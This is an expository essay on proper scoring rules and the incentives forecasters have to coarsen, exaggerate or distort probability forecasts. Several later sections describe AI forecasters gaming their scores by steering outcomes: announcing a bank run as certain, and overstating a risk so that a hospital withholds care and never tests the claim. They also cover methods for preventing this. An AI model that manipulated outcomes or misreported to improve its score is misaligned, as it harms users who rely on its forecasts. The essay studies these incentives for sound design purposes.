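Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish on scores for yes/no events. Under mild conditions, every proper score is a weighted sum of the losses of imaginary users, who each act when the forecast passes their own threshold, plus a part that the forecast can't affect. The score is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds, however narrow, carries some weight. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is much larger near 0% and 100%.

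Suppose a crowd of users have losses from carrying an umbrella that are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while getting soaked is still a loss of 1. Each user carries an umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds their carrying loss. If the forecaster merges 80% and 20% into 50%, users with carrying losses below 0.2 or above 0.8 don't change what they do. A user with a carrying loss of 0.3 loses an extra 0.05 on average, as before, and a user with a carrying loss of 0.5 loses the most, an extra 0.15. Plotted against carrying loss, these extra losses form a triangle with a base of 0.6 and a height of 0.15, so the crowd's average extra loss is ½ × 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.045. The Brier loss from merging the forecasts is 0.09, exactly twice the crowd's average.

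By Tasche's Theorem 3.4, a forecaster who drops some information has no grouping loss if and only if no user, at any threshold, could make better decisions with the full information.

A merely proper score gives some users no weight. The rule that gives a penalty point for a forecast on the wrong side of 50% puts all its weight on the user whose threshold is 50%. Its entropy rises in a straight line up to 50% and falls in a straight line after that, so merging cases on one side of 50% doesn't change the expected penalty. For example, suppose a forecaster gives 5% on half the days and 45% on the other half, then merges both into 25%. The expected penalty was 0.05 on the first half and 0.45 on the second, an average of 0.25, and it is still 0.25 after the merger. The Brier score would worsen by 0.04. Mergers across 50%, like the platform's, still worsen both scores.

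This rule's average score over many cases is the error rate, which Brehmer and Gneiting describe as the most popular performance measure for yes/no classification. If people select models by error rate, a model can therefore coarsen its forecasts a lot without changing its ranking.

Adding a little of a strictly proper score to a merely proper one makes the total strictly proper. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) has an example in which the forecaster's score is the benefit to a user who acts on the forecast. All forecasts that lead the user to the better action tie for best. Adding the Brier score with any weight below 0.25 makes the correct probability for that action the only best report. But strict propriety only guarantees that coarsening worsens the expected score, not by how much. If someone adds a hundredth of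 the Brier score to the wrong-side-of-50% rule, merging 5% and 45% worsens the total by just 0.0004.

### Small mergers cost very little

The Brier score also worsens very little when the merged probabilities are close together. Merging 48% and 52% into 50% worsens it by 0.02² = 0.0004. This gap is 15 times smaller than the gap between 20% and 80%, but the loss is 225 times smaller. Such a loss is called *second-order* because it shrinks with the square of the gap. In the umbrella crowd, only users with thresholds between 48% and 52% lose anything, and the worst-off loses just 0.01. As the gap shrinks, fewer users lose anything and each of them loses less.

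This merger around 50% worsens the log score by about 0.0008. The log loss from merging is also second-order, but it depends much more on which probabilities are merged and is much larger for rare events. Merging 1% and 5% into 3% also worsens the Brier score by 0.0004, but it worsens the log score by about 0.0075, over nine times as much as the merger around 50% (original working).

A small loss can take many forecasts to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives 48% or 52% and another gives 50% every day, over the same days. Their Brier scores differ by about 0.02 on any one day, in either direction depending on whether it rains. The average difference of 0.0004 is twice its standard error only after (2 × 0.02/0.0004)² = 10,000 forecasts. For the 80/20 forecaster, the daily difference has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so about 30 forecasts are enough (original working). Holzmann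 and Eulert prove that a standard statistical test, the Diebold–Mariano test, will eventually detect any difference of this kind, but they assume that errors in the forecasts have a negligible effect on the scores, which they call a "rather strong assumption".

Human forecasters' scores also suffer little from fine rounding and a lot from coarse rounding. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament to the midpoints of bins, as if the forecasters had used the vaguer vocabulary of intelligence reports. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two bins to bare phrases such as "we judge". The table shows how much the Brier score worsened on the average question.

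| Rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters (top 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 equal bins | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| 3 bins | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| 2 bins | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so high partly because their scores were already close to zero. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001, and rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625. On the median question, rounding to two bins worsened the superforecasters' score by 141.7%.

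Rounding a forecast to the midpoint of its bin does more than coarsen it, because the midpoint may not match how often the events in that bin happen. This can help a miscalibrated forecaster. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the most extreme forecasts into the outermost of seven bins, the log score of forecasters as a whole improved by 1.1% on average, probably because some of them had been overconfident. The result that coarsening always hurts applies to forecasters who were calibrated at the start.

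### What the score leaves out

Even a strictly proper score can elicit only the forecasts that the forecaster is allowed to give. DeGroot and Fienberg's theory assumes a fixed set of permitted probabilities. If these are ten percentage points apart, the best permitted Brier forecast is 80% whether the forecaster believes 76% or 84%, so the forecaster has no reason to work out which is right. The loss is small if the steps are small. For chances spread evenly within each step, rounding to the nearest permitted value raises the expected Brier score by an average of the square of the step divided by 12, or about 0.0008 for ten-point steps and 0.0002 for five-point steps (original working). If the only permitted forecasts were "likely" and "unlikely", the forecaster could report almost none of the differences between its probabilities.

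A score may also fail to reward extra knowledge when forecasters report only a single feature of a distribution, as an example from Holzmann and Eulert shows. Banks often forecast *value at risk*, the level that losses will exceed with only a small probability, such as 1%. Suppose a coin flip decides whether losses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or one with mean −2.33 and standard deviation 2. The 1% value at risk is 2.33 in both cases. A forecaster who has seen the coin therefore reports the same value as one who hasn't, and gets the same score, even though the bank should expect to break even in the first case and make a profit in the second. A strictly proper score for the whole distribution would, on average, reward the forecaster who has seen the coin.

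The same applies to any explanation that comes with a forecast. Suppose a forecaster writes a paragraph next to its 80%, and the scoring formula uses only the number and the outcome. There is still one best number to report, but the score is the same whether the paragraph is detailed, evasive or misleading.

### The premises

The result is a theorem, so the doubts about applying it to a trained forecaster concern its premises. Besides a strictly proper score and a free choice of probabilities, it needs the following:

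1. The forecaster has no outside stake. Even a small stake could be worth more than the second-order loss from a small merger.
2. The forecast doesn't change the outcome. The derivation holds the chance of rain fixed while the forecast varies. In the 2025 example, the Brier score alone gives the forecaster a reason to steer the user toward the worse action by understating the chance of success of the better one. The user then never tries the better action, so nobody finds out that the forecast for it was wrong.
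3. The forecaster can compute the probability given its whole information set, which for a trained model means enough capacity and enough training. Holzmann and Eulert's comparison is between ideal forecasters, and it covers only the case where one has all the information the other has.
4. Conditions stay the same. The expected score is an average over one particular mix of cases, and a forecaster that minimises it has no reason to separate cases that never occur in that mix.
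5. Somebody keeps scoring the forecasts. Once scoring stops, merging cases no longer costs the forecaster anything, and whether it still separates them depends on what it learned while the scoring lasted.

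## What if the forecaster gains from more than its score?

A forecaster with an outside stake has to weigh what it gains from being vague against what vagueness does to its score. For calibrated forecasts this trade-off takes a simple form. (The calculations in this section are original working unless the text credits them to a source.)

A calibrated forecaster that announces f has an expected Brier score of f(1 − f), or f − f². Its forecasts average to the base rate whatever it merges, so only the f² part depends on how it reports. If an announcement of f brings in u(f) from outside, the forecaster does best to maximise the average of

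u(f) + λf²

As in the persuasion problem, revealing everything is best if this payoff curve is convex. The score adds 2λ to the curve's second derivative everywhere, so the curve is convex if the outside stake satisfies u″(f) ≥ −2λ for all f. If the stake is smooth and its curvature is bounded, some finite λ is therefore large enough to make revealing everything optimal.

### A smooth stake

The financial platform that announces 15% or 85% has such a stake. In Jain and Perchet's formula, its payoff from user engagement is proportional to 2.65 − (2f − 1) ln(f/(1 − f)), a smooth curve that peaks at 50%. Its payoff from reputation is proportional to (f − ½)². For calibrated forecasts, the averages of (f − ½)² and f² differ only by a constant, so the weight on reputation has the same effect as λ. Here the weight on engagement is 1.

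The engagement payoff bends downward with a curvature of 1/(f²(1 − f)²), which is 16 at 50%. If λ is at most 8, the total curve is concave everywhere and the platform hides everything. If λ is above 8, the curve dips in the middle and has a peak on either side, and the platform announces the forecasts at those peaks. The peaks move outward as λ grows and reach the true chances when λ is about 27.6.

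| λ | Platform's announcements | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 50% | 0.25 |
| 12.8 | 15% or 85% | 0.1275 |
| 20 | 8% or 92% | 0.071 |
| 27.6 or more | 5% or 95% | 0.0475 |

A λ of 27.6 is enough only because this market has just two true chances. The engagement payoff's curvature rises to 443 near 5% and 95%, so guaranteeing full refinement for every mix of true chances between those values requires a λ of about 222. If some days had a 90% chance, a platform with a λ of 30 would still merge them with the 95% days.

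### A user who acts at a threshold

Many stakes jump at a particular probability because users switch actions there. The umbrella renter's customer carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 30%. Suppose each rental is worth 1 to the renter. To rent out umbrellas on the drier days at the smallest loss in score, it should announce 30% instead of 50%, grouping one 80% day with every five 20% days. This grouping adds 0.1² + ⅕ × 0.5² = 0.06 to the total Brier penalty for each 20% day, so the renter gains only if λ is below 1/0.06, or about 16.7.

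The score can win here because there is a gap between the 20% days and the 30% threshold. Now suppose the true chances range evenly from 0% to 100%, the user acts at 50% or more, and the forecaster gains 1 each time the user acts. The forecaster does best to merge all cases within some distance w of 50% into a forecast of exactly 50%, and to report honestly outside that band. The lower half of the band, a share w of all cases, now leads to action, so the forecaster gains w. The average Brier score worsens by the integral of x² from −w to w, which is 2w³/3. The net gain, w − 2λw³/3, is largest when

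w = 1/√(2λ)

At λ = 100, the band runs from about 43% to 57% and holds 14% of forecasts. At λ = 10,000, it holds 1.4%. Raising λ narrows the band but never closes it, because the gain shrinks in proportion to w while the loss shrinks in proportion to w³. No other strictly proper score would close it either. A proper score contributes a curve that is continuous between 0% and 100%, and adding it to a jump still leaves a jump, so the total can't be convex.

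The merger is also hard to detect from the score. At λ = 100, it worsens the average Brier score only from 0.1667 to 0.1669. A user who wants to act exactly when the event is more likely than not decides wrongly in 25.5% of cases instead of 25%.

### Exaggeration without a calibration check

So far the forecaster has had to stay calibrated. If users take its forecasts at face value and nobody checks calibration, it can treat each case separately, so it exaggerates instead of merging cases. For a case with a true chance of p, announcing 50% gains 1 and adds λ(0.5 − p)² to the penalty. At λ = 100, the gain exceeds the added penalty for every case between 40% and 50%, so the forecaster announces 50% for all of these and reports the cases above 50% honestly. The event then happens in only 45% of the cases where it announces 50%, which a calibration check would catch. To pass the check, the forecaster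 has to mix in cases from above 50%, which produces the merged band again.

If the forecaster's stake is linear in its forecast, such as u(f) = f, a calibrated forecaster has no reason to merge. Without a calibration check, a forecaster with the stake u(f) = f adds 1/(2λ) to every forecast that would stay at or below 1, which is half a percentage point at λ = 100.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes cancelling the expert's stake in the decision with a *compensation rule*, a payment that, added to that stake, makes the total a strictly proper score. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if she rents it. The mayor could pay him an ordinary score plus the value of the kickback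 whenever she chooses the park. He doesn't need to know her threshold in advance, as long as he can check afterwards which decision she took.

But the mayor needs to know how much the kickback is worth. Boutilier shows that if she knows it only roughly, there is still a limit on how far the expert will misreport, and the limit is tighter when her uncertainty is smaller or the total score is more curved. The curvature matters mainly near the threshold, so the mayor can concentrate it there. With the Brier score scaled by λ = 100, a stake of 1 can move a forecast by up to 10 percentage points. If the mayor compensates for all but 0.01 of that stake, the forecast can move by at most 1 percentage point.

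### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster with no outside stake can still have a reason to misreport if its forecast affects what happens. Such forecasts are called *performative*. Suppose a website forecasts whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and a confident forecast attracts backers. If the site announces f, the chance of success becomes

c(f) = 0.8f + 0.1

Only a forecast of 50% is still true after the site announces it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call such a forecast a *fixed point* and use fixed points as their standard of honesty in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). The honest 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the site announces 100%, the chance rises to 90% and the expected score is a better 0.10. Announcing 0% lowers the chance to 10% and gives the same expected score of 0.10.

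A forecaster normally controls only the second part of the expected Brier score, c(1 − c) + (f − c)². Here it controls both. Moving its forecast from 50% to 100% lowers the first part, uncertainty, by 0.16 and raises the second part, inaccuracy, by only 0.01.

Oesterheld and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that no strictly proper score avoids this problem. For any such score and any probability strictly between 0% and 100%, forecasts can influence the outcome so that this probability is the only fixed point, yet some dishonest report scores better. For example, if the outcome's probability always matched the forecast, every forecast would be honest, and the forecaster would pick one with a good score, such as 100% under the Brier rule. If something then pulled the probability very slightly toward 50%, only 50% would remain honest, but the scores would hardly change, and 100% would still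 score better than 50%.

The problem also arises outside contrived cases. Their Theorem 2 shows that, for influence functions drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%. Near an honest report, the penalty for inaccuracy grows roughly with the square of the error, while the uncertainty of the outcome usually changes in proportion to the change in the forecast. A small step away from honesty in one direction therefore usually improves the expected score. For example, if a forecast of f makes the true chance c(f) = 0.3f + 0.42, the honest forecast is 60%, but a forecast of 67.5% gets the best expected Brier score and makes the true chance about 62%.

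Under the Brier score, a best report f strictly between 0% and 100% misses the true chance by c′(f) × (f − ½), where c′(f) is the slope of the influence, so the error is at most half the slope. Under the log score, it is at most about 0.22 times the slope. In the toy simulations of Oesterheld and colleagues, errors above 5–10% were common. They show that special scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small for yes/no events if the influence's slope is limited, but not for forecasts with more than two outcomes.

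Forecasters under this pressure favor predictable outcomes, which may be bad for everyone else. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper AI that forecasts a bank run, with readers withdrawing their money when the forecast is high. In their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, meaning the chance of a run equals the published forecast. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so it gives an honest forecaster no reason to choose 10%, where the bank probably survives. A forecaster that optimizes only its score announces that a run is certain, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and lowers its score to 0.054.

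The pressure is often toward extreme forecasts rather than vague ones, but it can also lead a forecaster to give different cases the same forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be honest, because any forecast up to 70% leads to a risk of 90% and any higher forecast leads to a risk of 20%. The forecaster scores best by announcing exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care. The same is true of patients whose risk without extra care is 80%, so the hospital sees the same forecast for both types.

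### Forecasts for each action

The user can ask for a forecast under each action they might take. A hospital might be told that a patient's risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and both figures are correct whichever action it chooses. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that asking for forecasts this way guarantees a correct forecast if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action, and nothing else affects both the action and the outcome.

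Even when a correct forecast exists, reporting it may not earn the best score. If the hospital provides the extra care, the honest forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it doesn't, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The forecaster therefore does best to claim that the risk *with* extra care would be above 90%, so that the hospital withholds the care and never tests the claim. The paper proves that ordinary scores can't solve this in general, because there are always situations in which honest forecasts lead to a less predictable action.

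The paper offers a way around this by scoring only the inaccuracy, (f − c)², so that the forecaster gains nothing from making the outcome predictable. The user doesn't know c, but can estimate the inaccuracy from repeated outcomes. If the event happens in a share m of n cases with the same forecast and the same action, then

(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

is right on average, even with only two cases. In the crowdfunding example, the expected result is 0 for the honest 50% and 0.01 for 100%, so honesty wins.

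If the user groups cases by the announced forecast, this remedy no longer penalises a forecaster for being vague, because the estimate measures only calibration. The town forecaster who says 50% every day then has an expected score of 0, the same as the one who says 80% or 20%. The Brier score penalises this coarsening through the uncertainty term, which this method removes. To penalise it with the new score, the user would have to group cases by the evidence behind the forecasts, which would require already knowing which cases differ.

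### Later rounds

Even a forecaster with no stake in anything but its scores may accept a worse score now for better ones later. Suppose two groups of users ask equal numbers of questions. The forecaster's evidence supports forecasts of 80% or 20% on the first group's questions, and 98% or 2% on the second's. Honest answers give an average Brier score of about 0.090. If the forecaster coarsens its answers to the first group to 50% for a month, its average worsens to 0.135. If those users then leave, its average improves to 0.020 for every month after.

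*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes between an incentive that exists and one that a learning algorithm can detect. A system may get better results by driving away users who ask hard questions, but a *myopic* algorithm, which scores each output only by its immediate result, may never learn to do this. A system may also miss an incentive because it lacks the capacity or training to find it, so good behaviour in a test doesn't show that the incentive is absent. The paper therefore uses very simple test environments, in which a learner that can detect the incentive should also act on it.

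Human forecasters face similar incentives. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that someone who wants a low average Brier score should skip hard questions even if they know the exact probabilities. If their average is 0.16, any question with a probability between 20% and 80% is expected to make it worse, and a forecast between 40% and 60% will make it worse whatever happens. Forecasters who skip these questions withhold what they know, and no calibration check or score on the questions they do answer will reveal this.

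Several platforms averaged the Brier score over the days a question was open, which can also distort forecasts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event happens after two weeks, and otherwise the question closes after a year with the answer "no". The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that the forecast with the best expected score for those two weeks is 74%, even though the forecaster believes the chance is 10%. The distortion disappears if the first two weeks carry the same weight in both cases.

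### Contests

In a contest, a forecaster's reward depends only on how its score ranks against the others. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues consider two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first thinks she has a 20% chance of winning, because she wins only if the event doesn't happen. If she reports more than 90% instead, she thinks she has an 80% chance, because she then wins if the event happens.

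Some contestants do this deliberately. The winner of a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest run by Kaggle, a data science platform, said he modelled his competitors' submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. In one of Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, a forecaster who knew the exact probability distributions competed against 30 others on five questions. By distorting two forecasts, it raised its chance of finishing in the top three from 13.5% to 17.3%. The advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows.

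Contests also discourage forecasters from sharing their reasons. When a tournament on AI progress attracted few comments, the organisers made participants publish at least three. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, because sharing had begun to hurt their results.

Similar distortions can arise, even if no model plans anything, when a developer trains many models and keeps the one with the best score on a small test. If an event has an 80% chance, a model that reports 100% outscores one that reports 80% four times out of five, so selection favors overconfidence. A large test mostly removes this effect.

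Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic way of choosing the winner always makes honesty strictly best. Such a contest has only finitely many results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so different reports must sometimes do equally well. The researchers instead propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on its own score minus the average score of the others. In a simple version for two forecasters, each one's chance is 50% plus half the amount by which its Brier score beats the other's. The forecaster who believes 80% then has a slightly better chance of winning if she is honest (50.5%) than if she announces 91% (49.9%). A single lottery often picks the less accurate forecaster. But with many independent events, the researchers hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, which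 picks the most accurate forecaster almost every time.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson uses the same subtraction to stop forecasters from steering users toward predictable actions. Two or more forecasters each give a forecast for every action, and each one's score is its own strictly proper score minus the average of the others'. If the user switches to a more predictable action, all the strictly proper scores rise equally, so the differences between them stay the same.

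In the hospital example, suppose both forecasters claim that the risk with extra care is 95%, so the hospital withholds it and each scores zero. If one of them instead announces the true 20%, the hospital provides the care, because under Hudson's rule it believes the most favorable forecast for each action. The honest forecaster's Brier score is then better than the other's by (0.95 − 0.2)² = 0.56 on average, so the false claims can't last if both forecasters respond to their incentives. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the user takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest, and that only scores of this kind can achieve this without depending on which outcomes the user wants.

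The method also keeps the penalty for vagueness. If two forecasters both say 50% in the rainy town, each scores zero, and either can gain 0.09 per forecast by switching to 80% and 20%. But you can't tell from the joint score that both are being vague, because two fully refined forecasters also score zero.

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. He first used ordinary training on the log score, with the gradient also passing through the forecast's effect on the user's choice. The network became more accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate overall, and the user's results stopped improving early. Training against a copy of the same network avoided this. Training against a slightly different version of the network also removed manipulation that an earlier network had learned, and did so faster than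 only removing the incentive to manipulate.

The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves loosening this assumption to future work. The method also gives only weak incentives for honesty about actions that the user doesn't take. The user can strengthen these incentives by choosing actions on which the forecasters disagree, but then even slight errors can make the choice of action essentially random. The method removes only the motive to improve one's score by changing the outcome, so forecasters that share an interest beyond their scores could still gain by misleading the user together.

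### Training that ignores a forecast's effects

Developers can also try to remove the motive during training by treating past outcomes as fixed and teaching the model only to match them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the forecasts stabilize under repeated retraining of this kind, they do so at a fixed point. If the crowdfunding site starts by announcing 80%, the chance of success becomes 74%. After retraining, the site announces 74% and the chance becomes 69.2%. Further retraining brings the forecast down toward 50%, where it matches the actual chance of success.

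Retraining doesn't reliably lead to a good fixed point, though. In the bank example, a first forecast just above 60% leads step by step to 90%, and one just below 60% leads to 10%. In the hospital example, the forecasts jump back and forth across the 70% threshold and never settle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that when there are several self-fulfilling prophecies, even a purely predictive AI can in effect choose between them.

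Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a stricter version, called *consequence-invariant* training, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The model learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing in training rewards it for what happens after people use its forecasts. Developers also can't choose between versions of the model by how well they do after release. Later outcomes may enter the dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

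The model can still learn how a forecast would change the outcome, because it treats the announcement as another event whose effects it can predict. When there are several fixed points, separate code chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. In the bank example, people could make the code choose 10%. When there is no fixed point, the code can choose the forecast that comes closest to being one. In the hospital example, that is again 70%, so the patient would miss care unless a separate safety check blocked the forecast.

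Hudson lists ways a model might come to manipulate outcomes even when its training doesn't directly reward this. The model might search for the forecast with the best expected score. Developers or markets might select models by their results after release. A model trained only on historical data might also behave differently once its forecasts can affect what happens.

Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous model. The limit is the largest share of dangerous models at any level of training loss, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers should be small, but they don't derive values for an actual system. Their argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A forecaster could cause harm without either by giving a single shared forecast only to the cases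 just above and below a user's threshold.

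## Does a model with limited capacity keep all the information it could use?

The proof that strictly proper scores punish coarse forecasts assumes a forecaster that can compute the probability given its whole information set. A small model can't do this, so it has to leave something out, and the score then determines what. (The calculations in this section are original working unless the text credits them to a source.)

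### Room for one feature

Suppose storms hit the town on 10% of days, and a network has room for only one yes/no feature of its input. Feature A is a falling barometer, which occurs on half of all days. The chance of a storm is 18% on those days and 2% on the others. Feature B is a radar echo, which appears on 3% of days. The chance of a storm is 60% on those days and about 8.5% on the others. The network can be perfectly calibrated with either feature.

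A forecaster that forecasts 10% every day has a Brier score of 0.09 and a log score of 0.325. Using a feature lowers the Brier score by the average squared distance between the resulting forecasts and 10%. That is 0.08² = 0.0064 for A and 0.03 × 0.5² + 0.97 × 0.0155² = 0.0077 for B. The log score falls to 0.285 with A and to 0.301 with B.

| Feature | Forecasts | Brier gain | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
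| A (barometer) | 2% on half the days, 18% on half | 0.0064 | 0.040 |
| B (radar) | 60% on 3% of days, 8.5% on the rest | 0.0077 | 0.024 |

A network that minimises the Brier score therefore keeps the radar, and one that minimises the log score keeps the barometer. Both scores are strictly proper, but strict propriety only determines what a network should report given the information it has kept, not which information it should keep.

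The two scores differ because they weight users differently. Suppose each resident closes their storm shutters when the chance of a storm exceeds some threshold. Residents with thresholds between 2% and about 15% do better with the barometer forecasts, and those with thresholds between 15% and 60% do better with the radar forecasts. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it favours the radar forecasts, which are better over a wider range. The log score gives a threshold of 5% about five times the weight of one at 40%, which favours the barometer forecasts.

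The theorem on nested information implies that a network with room for both features would do at least as well under either score as a network with room for only one. The disagreement arises only because this network can't keep both.

### When all proper scores agree

Bröcker left the storm example open, since neither forecast can imitate the other. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives three conditions under which every score suited to forecasting an average, such as a probability, ranks two forecasts the same way. One forecaster must have all the information the other has, both models must be correctly specified, and neither may contain estimation error. If any condition fails, the ranking can depend on the score.

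One of his examples closely resembles the barometer and the radar. A quantity moves up or down by 1 with equal chance, and separately drops by 5 in a crisis, which happens 5% of the time. One forecaster sees the regular movement and the other sees the crisis signal. Scores that put more weight on errors at low forecasts favour the crisis forecaster, while scores with the opposite emphasis favour the other forecaster.

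The score also affects how a model uses the information it keeps, because the best version of a model that is too simple depends on the score. Patton considers a forecaster who fits a straight line to a curve, y = x² plus noise. When x has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, his formula gives a best slope of 2 under squared error. Two other scores give slopes of 1 and 4, although both would recover the true curve if the model could represent it.

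Limited data can have a similar effect. Patton compares two models that forecast a series from its own past values, each fitted to only 36 observations. The larger model has the correct form. The smaller one ignores three useful past values but still beats it under some scores, because it has fewer numbers to estimate.

*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2019) proves that one calibrated forecast, a, does at least as well as another, b, under every proper score if and only if a is larger in *convex order*, meaning that E[φ(a)] ≥ E[φ(b)] for every convex function φ. By a theorem of Volker Strassen, this is equivalent to the earlier test of whether blurring a can produce b. For yes/no events, the result extends one by DeGroot and Fienberg. Neither storm forecast can be produced by blurring the other, because the barometer never supports a forecast of 60% and the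 radar never supports one of 2%.

One forecaster can beat another under every proper score without having all of the other's information. In the rainy town, a barometer that supports rain forecasts of 80% or 20% beats a separate instrument that supports 60% or 40%. A model with room for only one of them should keep the barometer, but it then loses useful information. If the instruments err independently, using both would split the barometer's 80% days into some with about an 86% chance of rain and others with about 73%.

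Strictly proper scores can rank forecasts differently when the forecasts are wrong in different ways. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) compares two forecasts of a quantity that follows a standard normal distribution, one with a standard deviation that is too large by some factor and one with a standard deviation that is too small by the same factor. The wide forecast scores better under the log score, the narrow one scores better under the continuous ranked probability score (a strictly proper score common in meteorology), and the two score equally under a third strictly proper score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that such disagreements persist even with infinite data, and concludes that people have to choose the score to suit the application.

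Patton recommends telling forecasters in advance which score will be used, so that they can fit their models to it. This helps only if the model is flexible enough to adapt to the score. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, simulated financial returns and fitted overly simple models to various proper scores. When they also fixed the model's average return at zero, the model couldn't shift its forecasts toward extreme returns. Fitting it to a score that rewards accuracy about extremes then no longer reliably gave the best result on that score.

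### Paying for information

A forecaster may also leave information out because getting it takes effort. It checks another instrument only if the expected improvement in its score outweighs the effort. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, call this improvement the *information gain*. For a calibrated forecaster, it equals the added resolution. If the effort of checking either storm instrument is equivalent to 0.007 on the Brier scale, the forecaster checks the radar but not the barometer.

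A bigger payment per point would always encourage more effort, so researchers look for the scoring rule that gives the strongest incentive within a fixed range of payments. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) studies a forecaster who can look at the evidence either once or not at all. The best rule in this case is V-shaped, and the payment depends on which side of the starting probability the forecast falls on.

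*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes a project with a 50% chance of success, which an assessment will change to either 75% or 25%. Under a rule that pays 1 for a forecast on the correct side of 50% and 0 otherwise, the assessment raises the analyst's expected payment from 0.5 to 0.75. Under a quadratic rule that pays 1 minus the Brier score, it raises the expected payment only from 0.75 to 0.8125. If the assessment costs the analyst 0.1, the analyst will carry it out under the first rule but not under the second.

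However, the first rule, which best rewards a single look, is proper but not strictly proper, so it gives the forecaster no reason to report precisely what the look revealed. Li and colleagues note in a footnote that adding a little of a strictly proper score would fix this, but the penalty for reporting less precisely would then be small.

This conflict largely disappears for a forecaster that learns in many small steps. Under the first rule, an analyst who already believes 70% gains nothing from evidence that would change this to 68% or 72%, because both are above 50%. The quadratic rule rewards every such step. Chen and Yu find that the quadratic score gives the best guaranteed incentive of any smooth score as the steps become very small. The log score is best for a forecaster who learns about a biased coin by tossing it repeatedly. They limit the average payment rather than each payment,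 because the log score can be arbitrarily bad on a single forecast.

Human forecasters may also coarsen their reports because they dislike risk, even if they have no stake in what users do. Liu and Saona multiply the quadratic payments by 100, so an analyst who honestly reports 75% gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst prefers the certain 75, and one who reports 50% after both good and bad assessments remains calibrated but reveals nothing.

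The payments can be adjusted if the analyst's attitude to risk is known. Liu and Saona prove that a single set of payments that must work for every degree of risk aversion can reveal little more than which side of 50% the analyst's belief is on. Ordinary network training minimises the average loss, so it gives a model no comparable reason to make its forecasts more cautious.

Training does seem to involve a trade-off between a feature's benefit and its complexity. According to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, networks behave as if they were minimising

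K + N × L

where K is the length of the shortest description of the model, N is the number of training cases, and L is the average amount by which its log score exceeds the best possible one. A more complex feature is worth adopting once its total saving over all N cases exceeds the length it adds to the description.

Suppose describing each new distinction takes 1,000 nats, the natural-log unit of information. For a learner that starts from a constant forecast, the barometer saves that many nats in about 25,000 days and the radar in about 42,000. Separating 48% days from 52% days saves only 0.0008 nats per day, so it takes 1.25 million days. Such a learner therefore makes fine distinctions last, and it may omit them even when it has the capacity for them.

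Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. Each image also had a colour, which was easy to use but less reliable than the digit's shape, and a small watermark, which was informative but required memorising many patterns. As the data grew, the networks switched between features in the way the theory predicted. The benchmark is small and partly artificial, so the experiment supports the form of the trade-off more than any particular threshold for a large model.

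### Information that a model can't use

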